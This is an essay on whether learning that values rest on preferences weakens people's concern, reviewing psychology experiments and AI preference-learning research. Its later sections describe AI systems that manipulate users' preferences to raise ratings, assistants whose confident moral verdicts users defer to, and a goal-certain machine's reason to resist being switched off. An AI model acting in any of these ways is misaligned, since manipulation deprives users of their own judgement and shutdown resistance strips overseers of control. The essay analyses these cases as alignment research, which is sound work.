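Tage Rai and Keith Holyoak reported two experiments in *Exposure to moral relativism compromises moral behavior* (2013). In the first, some participants read a relativist argument for tolerating female genital mutilation and others read an absolutist argument against it. Those who read the relativist argument were more likely to cheat to win a raffle than either those who read the absolutist one or a control group. In the second experiment, participants read either an absolutist or a relativist definition of morality. Those who read the absolutist definition said they were less willing to commit petty theft.

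The first experiment changed more than people's view of what morality is. One group read that we should tolerate a practice most of them probably found appalling, and the other read that we should condemn it. Reading a clever defence of an appalling practice may make someone feel less strict about a raffle, whatever she thinks about the source of value. Relativism also doesn't have to lead to tolerance. If value rests on preferences, the girls' preferences count too, and a subjectivist can condemn the practice for their sake. The second experiment is a fairer comparison because it varied only the definition, but it measured only what people said they would do.

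Rai and Holyoak found that relativism made people behave worse than the control group, whereas Young and Durwin found no difference between antirealism and the control. This may be because Rai and Holyoak used a full argument rather than a single question, or because they measured cheating rather than giving. The difference could also be due to chance.

More experiments would help to decide between these explanations, but neither study seems to have been independently replicated. FORRT's *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists 58 studies from the journal that published both papers, and neither is among them. The list gives some reason for caution about the journal's other findings from that period, since only 12 of the 38 studies with a replication on record have a successful one. Researchers may prefer to repeat findings they already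 doubt, so we can't conclude that two thirds of the journal's results are wrong. But one of the failed replications was of a 2013 experiment in which people who disbelieved in free will conformed more, part of a larger literature with the same basic design as Young and Durwin's study.

### What happened to the free-will experiments

In *The Value of Believing in Free Will* (2008), Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler tested whether people cheat more when they come to believe that human behaviour is predetermined. Participants in the first experiment read either a passage that explained behaviour by genes and environment or a neutral one. They then did maths problems on a computer. The researchers told them to solve the problems themselves, although a fault in the program would reveal the answers. Those who read the determinist passage let the program show them more answers, and a weaker belief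 in free will seemed to account for the difference.

This experiment was better in some ways than those on morality, since it measured the belief it was meant to change. Still, FORRT's *The Value of Believing in Free Will* records three attempts to replicate it, all of which failed. Two of the three come from a single project, so they are not independent, but a separate team, Embley, Johnson and Giner-Sorolla, also found in 2015 that arguments against free will had no effect on cheating.

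In *Many Labs 5* (2020), Buttrick and colleagues tested whether earlier replications had failed because participants hadn't understood the passage or because the questionnaire was too crude to detect a change in belief. They ran the experiment in its original form and in a revised one. The revised questionnaire measured belief in free will more reliably, but the revisions made no difference to the outcome, and neither version of the experiment produced a clear effect on cheating.

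Oliver Genschow and colleagues then combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished, in *Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences*. Reading about determinism changed what people said about free will, but the effects on behaviour came mainly from studies with too few participants to be reliable. An article in Nautilus concludes from this that neither believing nor disbelieving in free will affects what people do in any way we might care about.

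That conclusion is probably too strong. Someone who reads a page about determinism and then reports less belief in free will on a questionnaire may not have changed the belief she relies on when she blames her brother for being late. The experiments show that a short text has little effect on conduct a few minutes later, but not what would happen if someone stopped believing in free will altogether. Still, they give reason to expect that the effects of Young and Durwin's questions and of Rai and Holyoak's texts would shrink if other researchers repeated those studies with many more people.

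FORRT's *Prosocial Benefits of Feeling Free*, however, records a successful 2023 replication of the finding that people who believe in free will are more willing to help others. This is a correlation, so people who believe in free will may help more because of something else about them. The same replication found that belief in dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the body, predicted helping better than belief in free will did.

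The same problem would arise for a survey finding that people who believe in objective values are happier or find more meaning in their lives. Religion, for instance, could explain both, because it often provides company as well as teaching that values are objective. Or low mood could come first and make values seem less real, as it may have done for Tolstoy. Following the same people over several years would show whether the mood or the belief usually changes first, but something else could still cause both.

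### Whether people think values are objective

Kahane's prediction and premise 2 of the undermining argument both assume people believe that a thing's value doesn't depend on whether they care about it. If most people never believed this, they have little to lose by accepting subjectivism.

Psychologists have usually tested whether people think values are objective in one of two ways. In a 2008 study, Goodwin and Darley showed people statements, such as one saying that it is morally good to give much of one's income anonymously to charity, and asked whether each was true, false, or "an opinion or attitude". They counted "true" and "false" as objectivist answers. Other researchers describe a disagreement. In one study, children between five and nine were told that Sarah thinks it is all right to hit and kick other children and Sophie thinks it is wrong. The children were then asked whether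 only one of them was right or both were.

People's answers depend a good deal on the example. Goodwin and Darley found that people treated moral statements as more objective than statements about etiquette or taste, but treated some moral statements as more objective than others. People also give more relativist answers when the two sides have less in common. In *Folk Moral Relativism*, participants were less inclined to say that one side must be wrong when the disagreement was with someone from a very different culture, or with an extraterrestrial. FORRT's *Folk Moral Relativism* records a successful replication, so this pattern is better supported than the results of the experiments on conduct. Its meaning is less clear, because participants may have supposed that an extraterrestrial wouldn't understand what stabbing does to a human being. That would make them more forgiving of its opinion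 without making them relativists.

Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, identify ten faults in the questions usually used to test whether people are objectivists about morality. For example, a subjectivist can say that "stealing is wrong" is true if she thinks that people's attitudes make it true, but Goodwin and Darley's method would count her as an objectivist. When asked about two children who disagree about kicking, someone who says that both are right may only mean that both have understandable reasons for their views, and someone who says that only one is right may just be expressing her own disapproval of kicking.

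Pölzler and Wright therefore began by teaching participants the difference between making a moral judgement and making a claim about the nature of morality. They tested whether people had understood it, and explained it again to those who hadn't. They then asked the same question in several ways. In one task, participants had to choose which of several things morality most resembles:

- science or mathematics, where there are facts for us to discover
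- religion, where God determines what is right
- social conventions, which a culture determines
- personal taste, which each individual determines
- superstition, which rests on a mistake
- exclamations such as "Yeah!"

Most participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. Many thought that the truth of a moral claim depends both on their own moral beliefs and on the dominant beliefs in their culture.

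If these answers reflect what people think, they count against premise 2 as a claim about everyone. They also fit the explanation that people learned nothing new from Young and Durwin's antirealist question. Most of these participants presumably still cared about their families and objected to theft, so it seems that many people can accept some form of subjectivism and keep such concerns. This would count against Mackie's prediction only if the participants had once believed in objective values and then stopped.

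But the answers are hard to apply directly to Ana. In Pölzler and Wright's main question, the options about individuals and cultures make right and wrong depend on what people *believe* is right or wrong. That is closer to Dorsey's judgement subjectivism than to a theory that bases value on what people want. The questions are also about morality, and a person could think that promises bind her only because her culture says so, but still think that her daughter or a rainforest would be worth loving whatever anyone believed.

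A more basic doubt is whether people have any view for the questions to measure. Lance Bush and David Moss argue in *Misunderstanding Metaethics* (2020) that most participants don't take such questions to be about the nature of morality, or at least not in the way researchers intend. If they are right, we can learn little from the earlier surveys about how many people are objectivists. Pölzler and Wright's training is a sensible response, but someone who has just learned the distinction may be forming her first opinion about it. Her answer after ten minutes of instruction may differ from what she assumed when she last gave to charity.

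People may also have social reasons for their answers. *Signaling (in)tolerance* (Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, 2024) notes that judgements about objectivity vary dramatically between moral issues and under different social influences, and looks for an explanation in how people evaluate one another. Saying that there is no right answer may make a person seem tolerant if the issue is abortion, but will make them seem monstrous if it is slavery. Social pressure could also have affected Young and Durwin's first experiment, since someone who has just told a stranger that some things are simply right or wrong may find it awkward to refuse him money for poor children.

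Bush and Moss's doubt is a problem for both sides of the debate about Ana. If most people have no view about where value comes from, premise 2 is false of them on its stronger reading, which would help subjectivists. But we also couldn't say that these people accepted subjectivism and went on caring, because they never accepted it.

### An experiment on the worry itself

None of these experiments tests whether people care less about a thing after learning that its value rests on preferences. In the closest one, run online, Young and Durwin told participants that everyone has to discover his or her own moral truths. But "discover" suggests that the truths already exist, and the participants thought about the matter for perhaps a minute.

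A direct test would need people who already care about something for its own sake, such as volunteers or regular donors to a conservation fund. It could go like this:

1. Several weeks beforehand, the researchers ask participants what they think makes the thing valuable, whether it could matter only by mattering to people, and whether they would still want it if it had no independent value. They mix these questions with many others and also measure mood.
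2. They assign participants at random to a short course. One course defends the view that preferences constitute value, a second defends objective value, a third defends nihilism, and a fourth deals with an unrelated puzzle, such as whether numbers exist. The courses are equally long and difficult.
3. Afterwards, they check what participants believe by asking them to apply it. Someone who has accepted the preference view should say, for example, that a thing nobody has ever wanted, or would want, has no value. The check must not ask how much she cares.
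4. They record gifts of participants' own money, hours of volunteering and cancelled standing orders. They also ask how much participants care and whether they would mind caring less, since Mill kept up his work while his feelings were dead.
5. They repeat these measurements after a month and after a year.

The most important comparison is between the first course and the fourth, which covered numbers. If people who took the first course gave less and cared less than those who took the fourth, and the difference lasted, the undermining worry would be correct about how people react. If only the course on objective value had an effect, and it increased giving, the result would resemble Young and Durwin's. It would show that believing in objective value can strengthen a concern, but not that a concern weakens when someone learns that its value rests on preferences.

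The researchers would also want to know who is affected. If the argument about Lena and Karl is right, the first course should have little effect on people who share Lena's view of mattering. It should have a large effect on people who share Karl's view, or who, like the man who broke his fast, care about a thing only if it has independent value.

Such a study would have to be large. If the course on preferences reduced concern by a fifth of a standard deviation, the researchers would need about 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of that size between the course's effects on people like Lena and on people like Karl, they would need about 780 in each of four groups, or more than 3,100 in all.

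The experiment would also be hard to run responsibly. Researchers normally tell participants afterwards about anything misleading in an experiment, but they could not honestly say that a philosophical argument was misleading if it might be sound. They would have to exclude people who were depressed and keep in touch with the rest, particularly those on the nihilism course. It would be cheaper to follow students whom a university had assigned by lottery to a course on the nature of value or to another philosophy course. Researchers would lose some control over what the students read, but the students would have a whole term to think about it, which is closer to how Ana came to her view.

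## What follows for systems that infer human preferences

A researcher could ask Ana whether her concern for the forest depends on a belief in independent value. Many AI systems instead use people's choices, clicks and ratings to estimate what they want. This is called preference inference, and companies use it to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and a program called a preference model learns to predict which answer they will choose. Developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the preference model scores highly. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who's in Charge?* that developers now also train on data generated from written principles, but that human feedback still plays a central role.

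### From choices to utilities

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the model of choice that most of these systems rely on. It assumes that people usually choose what they prefer but sometimes slip, and that they slip less often when more is at stake. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best. With two options, A and B, this gives:

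> P(A) = exp(βU_A) / (exp(βU_A) + exp(βU_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U_A − U_B)))

If we set β to 1 and write d for the difference in utility, the formula becomes P = 1/(1 + exp(−d)). A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a difference of 2 gives 88 per cent.

A program fits utilities to data by looking for the differences in utility that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose an app sends a woman's spare change to a charity each week, and she picks a rainforest fund over the city's parks 88 times out of 100. The best-fitting difference is the natural logarithm of 88/12, or about 2. If her other choices put the parks 1 above a museum, the program adds the two differences and predicts that she would pick the rainforest over the museum 95 per cent of the time, although she has never faced that choice.

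The fit depends on assumptions that the choices can't confirm. A difference of 4 with β at 0.5 predicts the same behaviour as a difference of 2 with β at 1. So does a difference of −2 with β at −1, which would mean the woman prefers the parks and reliably picks what she likes less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a bias towards simpler models does not exclude such perverse explanations, so developers have to rule them out by assumption.

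### Two people with the same record

Rosa and Ivan both use the app, and both have picked the rainforest 88 times out of 100. Rosa's preference is categorical. Ivan prefers the rainforest only on the condition that its survival has independent value, which he believes it does. We can write the difference in utility for each of them as

> d = a + bv

where v is 1 for someone who believes that the forest has independent value and 0 for someone who doesn't. The number a is the part of the preference that doesn't need the belief, and b is the part that does.

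| | a | b | Picks the rainforest while believing in independent value | Picks it after accepting subjectivism |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rosa | 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| Ivan | 0 | 2 | 88% | 50% |

As long as both of them hold the belief, their choices reveal only the sum of a and b, which is 2 in each case. More choices of the same kind would not help the program tell them apart. It could do so only if their beliefs changed or if somebody asked them.

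It might also be slow to detect the change. Suppose that after accepting subjectivism Ivan makes 20 more choices and picks the rainforest in 10. A program that pools all his choices would estimate that he picks the rainforest about 82 per cent of the time (98 out of 120). Giving more weight to recent choices would correct the estimate sooner, but it wouldn't show why he changed, or that his preference would return if someone talked him out of subjectivism.

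Ivan's preference is conditional by assumption. Neither the example nor the surveys in the last section show whether many people are like him.

Ivan's 50 per cent is ambiguous too. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish indifference from conflict. Someone deciding whether a runaway trolley should spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag has no reason to pick either, while someone choosing between her mother and a thousand strangers has very strong reasons on both sides. If forced to answer, both may do so arbitrarily, and the usual models treat their hesitation as noise. A woman torn between the rainforest and her city's parks might have the same record of choices as Ivan, who no longer minds which gets the money.

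Flanigan and Si also prove that comparisons between single cases cannot reveal the wishes that depend most strongly on a rule as a whole, even to a learner who knows that people might have them. For example, a person may want an automated rule not to harm protected groups disproportionately, and whether a decision meets that wish depends on what the rule does in all the other cases. In their simulations, letting simulated respondents report that they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. Real people, however, may find it hard to tell whether they are conflicted or indifferent.

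### Changing people so that they are satisfied

Systems that estimate preferences usually act on their estimates, which can change those preferences. Suppose a news service can afford to produce only one format. Of its 100 users, 70 want long reporting and 30 want short clips. The service could publish long reporting and satisfy 70 of them, or it could publish clips so easy to watch that everyone gradually loses patience with anything longer.

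| What the service does | Users who get what they want in the end | Users who wanted that format originally |
|---|---:|---:|
| Publishes long reporting and changes nobody | 70 | 70 |
| Publishes clips and turns everyone towards them | 100 | 30 |
| Publishes long reporting and turns everyone towards it | 100 | 70 |

On the satisfaction reading, making everyone prefer clips is better than leaving their preferences alone, and just as good as making everyone prefer long reporting. If clips are cheaper to make, the service should choose clips. On the object reading, if we judge by the users' original preferences, the service has got rid of something more valuable than clips. But if we judge by the preferences they end up with, clips are more valuable on this reading too. So the object reading gives us a reason to keep long reporting only if we can explain why the earlier preferences count.

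In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke argues that preference utilitarianism as usually stated can't explain this. The theory requires people's preferences to match the facts, and we can produce a match by changing either. Sometimes changing the preference seems right. If a teenager with a terrible voice longs to be a pop star, her parents might try to interest her in painting or sport.

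Zinke then imagines a preference adjustment machine, which deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and gives her very strong preferences for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, she will passionately want it to be even. Plugging everyone into the machine would satisfy everyone's preferences completely, but few people would call that a moral triumph. People want nobody to tamper with their preferences, but that doesn't help, because the machine could remove that preference first.

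Zinke considers avoiding this result by adopting the principle that we should satisfy people's actual preferences first and change them only when satisfying them is impossible. She doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify this principle, because the natural justification appeals to autonomy, and on this theory only satisfaction is good. The object reading does a little better, because if long reporting itself is good, removing the wish for it achieves nothing good. But Rabinowicz could not say why actual people's wishes should determine what is good in merely possible worlds, and it is similarly hard to say why this year's wishes should outrank next year's.

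A system can change people without its designers intending it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model a person, Bob, whose ratings depend on his state of mind, which the system's actions can alter. At first Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and he rates the first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total is zero after the second exposure and positive from the third. A system that plans for at least three exposures therefore gets the highest total by converting him.

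We could instead judge everything by Bob's initial ratings, so that the system has no reason to convert him. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the developers measured his preferences, the system's best policy is to keep him one, even if he later begins to doubt. Carroll and colleagues also adapt a case of Parfit's, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial ambition would make him a poet and keep encouraging him while he was miserable.

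They compare eight objectives of this sort and conclude that each one either rewards objectionable influence or is far too cautious. The most cautious objective lets the system act only if its policy is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. This would protect the readers of long reporting, but it could also stop an assistant from teaching someone to love opera if he would have disliked the idea beforehand.

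Such a cautious rule has an odd consequence for Ivan. Suppose he asks an assistant whether anything has value independently of what people want, and there is a sound argument that nothing does. Hearing the argument will make him stop preferring the rainforest, which is a bad outcome by his current preferences, so the rule would require the assistant to keep quiet. Most people would think it legitimate to change someone's mind by honestly answering a sincere question, but not by wearing down their patience.

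Carroll and colleagues observe that two cases can have the same mathematical structure even when the influence seems sinister in one and welcome in the other. So we need something outside the model to distinguish arguing with Ivan from wearing him down. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the same problem for any system that developers judge only by how well it satisfies the preferences people express. That test can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that shapes what they want.

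### Present or extrapolated preferences

Developers could try not to rely on people's present preferences. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. Roughly, the system would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and then act where those predicted wishes agreed. No one has yet turned this proposal into a working method.

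It is a theory of idealised preference applied to everyone at once, so it faces Carlsmith's question of which procedure counts as idealising. It also faces Miriam's problem, since she stood to lose half of what she cared about by learning the truth about value. Suppose that 40 of the app's users are like Rosa and 60 are like Ivan. All of them now pick the rainforest 88 per cent of the time, so they seem nearly unanimous. If subjectivism is true and the extrapolation takes it into account, the predicted figure falls to about 65 per cent (0.4 × 88 + 0.6 × 50), and only the 40 users like Rosa still care which charity gets the money.

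A developer could tell the system to correct people's beliefs about ordinary facts but leave alone their beliefs about the source of value. In Miriam's case, an exemption like this looked like a way to get the answer we want. It is easier to defend here, because the system might be wrong about subjectivism. If it overrides 60 people's wishes based on a disputed philosophical theory, and the theory is false, it has destroyed something they had good reason to want.

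Carroll and colleagues classify Yudkowsky's proposal as one that treats a single set of preferences as correct. Somebody has to decide which set that is. A system that serves those preferences also may not produce a person who has them, as Derek's case shows.

### Values that outlive their concepts

A person or machine can also learn that the things its goals refer to don't exist. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature. The agent's model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not fundamental, and may not appear at all, its goal no longer refers to anything.

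De Blanc proposed translating each state of the new model into states of the old one and then applying the old goal. If U gives the utility of the old states and φ translates new states into old ones, the utility of a new state s is U(φ(s)). He chose the translation that let each model predict the other's movements and observations as accurately as possible.

De Blanc tried his method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and then discovers that there are five squares. In the best of ten runs, his program matched left end with left end and right end with right end, and split the middle square of the five about equally between the two middle squares of the four. The agent should therefore still walk to the right-hand end, as most of us would expect. De Blanc called the method ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for large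 models.

He added that human beings face such crises too. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, took up this remark in a 2012 essay, *Ontological Crisis in Humans*. He imagined a robot whose goal is to collect loose change around its owner's house. A prankster then replaces its model of everyday objects with one based on particle physics, which doesn't list coins.

Ivan is in a similar position when he accepts subjectivism. In his old picture of the world, the forest's survival had independent value. His new picture contains the same forest and some people who want it to survive. He would observe the same things under either picture, so a translation chosen for its predictions would match the surviving forest in one to the surviving forest in the other, and his wish for it to survive would carry over.

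That would be right if Ivan loved the forest all along and had described it in mistaken terms. But if he meant the condition, the translation gives him an unconditional wish he never had. This problem doesn't arise in the corridor, because the agent wanted to stand at the right-hand end however many squares there were. So we can't use the method to decide whether Ivan's wish should survive. We would have to ask him what he wanted, and he may not have decided.

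### Whether preferences are the right target

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that machines should aim to satisfy human preferences, remain uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from human behaviour. A machine certain of its goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, but Russell thought an uncertain machine would have a reason to let them.

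For example, suppose an assistant that manages the conservation fund's money is considering selling a piece of land. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the trustees would value the sale at +40 and a 40 per cent chance that they would value it at −60. If it sells without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 60 = 0. If it asks first, and the trustees veto a sale they don't want, the expected value is 0.6 × 40 = 24. It does better by asking, provided the trustees know what they want.

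An uncertain system can also allow that Ivan's preference may be conditional. Suppose it gives this even odds. It should then expect that if he accepts subjectivism, he will pick the rainforest 69 per cent of the time, halfway between 88 and 50. Because both hypotheses predict his present choices equally well, those odds should not change however many of these choices the system observes. Russell's approach does give it a reason to ask Ivan.

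Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that the trouble lies in aiming at preferences at all. They attribute four assumptions to the "preferentist" approach:

- People's behaviour is close to what would best satisfy their preferences.
- Being rational consists in maximising expected utility.
- Aligning a system with one person means satisfying her preferences.
- Aligning it with many people means satisfying their combined preferences.

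Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject all four. The most important objection here is that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which a ranking leaves out. Ivan's ranking, for example, leaves out the belief it depends on. They propose that systems should instead follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards.

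This would change how we understand the ratings used in training. An annotator who marks one answer as better than another may be judging it as an answer of a certain kind, not revealing what she wants for herself. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) interprets ratings this way and adds that developers collect them once and train on that snapshot, while users and the world keep changing.

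A role standard would help the donation app with Ivan. A good assistant in that role would follow his instructions, check with him if his choices suddenly changed, and not try to alter his philosophical views. It could do this without working out whether his preference was categorical.

Russell uses "preference" for everything a person might care about, including other people's lives and the distant future. His defenders can therefore reply that much of the criticism applies to the crude models developers use to estimate preferences, not to preferences as a target. Russell also doesn't assume that preferences are fixed, since he co-wrote the paper about Bob and Derek. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that if a preference can be about anything, telling developers to aim at preferences gives them very little guidance.

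Another reply is that if the negotiated standards bind developers because people have agreed to them, the standards seem to rest on what people want from AI systems. A subjectivist could then accept the proposal as a recommendation to serve people's preferences about how machines should behave. In that case the undermining worry applies to the standards as well.

*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) agrees that developers shouldn't simply match AI systems to people's preferences, and proposes a minimum standard that no system may violate. The paper acknowledges that this standard rules out many preferences people actually have. An objectivist can defend it by saying that some things are wrong whatever anyone wants. A subjectivist has to find preferences that support it, perhaps idealised ones, and explain why they outrank the preferences it excludes.

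The critics seem to be right that a record of choices is a poor guide to what people value. They haven't shown that value comes from anything other than what people want, and they don't need to. Russell could accept almost all their advice about how to learn what people care about and still call it learning their preferences.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values to find out how common the preference-based approach is. It found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. However, the review drew its sample from 576 papers that cite at least one of four influential works on learning from human feedback or on training helpful assistants, and such papers are more likely than others to treat preferences as the thing to learn. The sample also stops at 2024, so it leaves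 out the recent methods of asking people about their values directly.

### Asking people for their reasons

A person's rating of an answer may express a deep moral commitment or a passing taste, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that the usual training method treats the two alike. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) similarly objects that a record of someone putting her career before her relationships doesn't show whether she is ambitious or under pressure from other people. Preference records also cannot express the idea that honesty matters because it makes trust possible.

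Edelman and colleagues recommend "thick models of value", which would represent what a value is for and how it connects to other values. For example, an assistant might ask a man who wants to be healthy what he hopes for, and learn that he wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. They also want such models to distinguish a change of values that a person would endorse on reflection from one that results from pressure or manipulation. They say this work is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

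Flanigan and Si propose instead to ask people for their priorities in their own words and then interpret their choices in light of those priorities. Someone who said she wanted to save as many lives as possible and also protect her family would have told the system in advance why some comparisons were hard for her.

Either method might distinguish Rosa from Ivan. If they were asked why they pick the rainforest, Rosa might talk about the parrots, while Ivan might say that the forest matters whatever anyone thinks of it. But Rosa could easily say what Ivan says, because people often talk that way about things they love, even when their love doesn't depend on its being true. The interviewer would then have to ask whether she would still want the forest to survive if it had value only because people wanted it. People may only be guessing when they answer, and the question might give some of them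 the worry for the first time.

The change in Ivan when he accepts subjectivism is also hard to classify. Nobody has manipulated him, and on reflection he may endorse giving up a wish whose condition isn't met. The change would then be legitimate by Edelman and colleagues' standard, even if he was sorry about it.

### Whether assistants change what people value

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for signs that assistants distort people's judgements. They analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. One version of Claude screened out conversations where such distortion was very unlikely, such as routine technical work. A more capable version then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one step of a human rater's, but this is a loose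 standard on a four-step scale because it counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe".

One thing they measured was "value judgment distortion potential", which arises when a user hands moral judgements over to the assistant. In a mild case, she occasionally asks what it thinks. In a severe one, she relies on it systematically to tell her what is right. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these rates:

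| Level | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Mild | about 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | about 1 in 210 |
| Severe | about 1 in 2,100 |

The moderate and severe cases came to 7,883 conversations, or about 1 in 190. Users most often asked Claude to judge someone in their lives or their own behaviour, with questions such as "am I wrong". Claude gave confident answers, for example that a partner was manipulative, and users seldom disagreed.

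These figures measure opportunities for distortion, not changes in anyone's values. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had occurred, and found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. They detected no distorted value judgements, but warn that they may have missed some, because they could detect a distortion only if the user gave some sign of it, such as regret, in the same conversation.

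They also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Ratings were below average when there were signs that a user had actually made a distorted value judgement or taken a distorted action. People who choose to rate a conversation may not be typical, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. But this suggests that ratings given on the spot can favour conversations that some people will later regret.

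Training on such ratings needn't make the problem worse. With Claude's help, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, such as a direct verdict on a moral question the user should perhaps settle herself. They generated up to 32 answers to each prompt and picked the one that a standard preference model scored highest. Picking from more answers barely changed the rate of disempowering ones, so this preference model neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged them.

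One of the study's examples is close to Ana's case. A person who believes a forest matters is deciding whether to support a development that would clear it. An assistant presses her, without her noticing, into the view that economic needs should come first. Sharma and colleagues would call her new judgement inauthentic because it doesn't fit her values, which they understand as deep principles that guide her across many situations. But if the assistant changed those principles too, her new judgement would fit her new values. To object to that, a subjectivist needs a reason to give authority to the person's earlier values, just as in the case of the news clips.

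None of this work directly tests the undermining worry. Sharma and colleagues didn't measure what users thought about the source of value, and they had no comparison group of people who talked to a friend or to nobody. They also examined each conversation separately, so they could not have linked a user's discussion of subjectivism with Claude to her cancelling a donation to a rainforest fund three weeks later.
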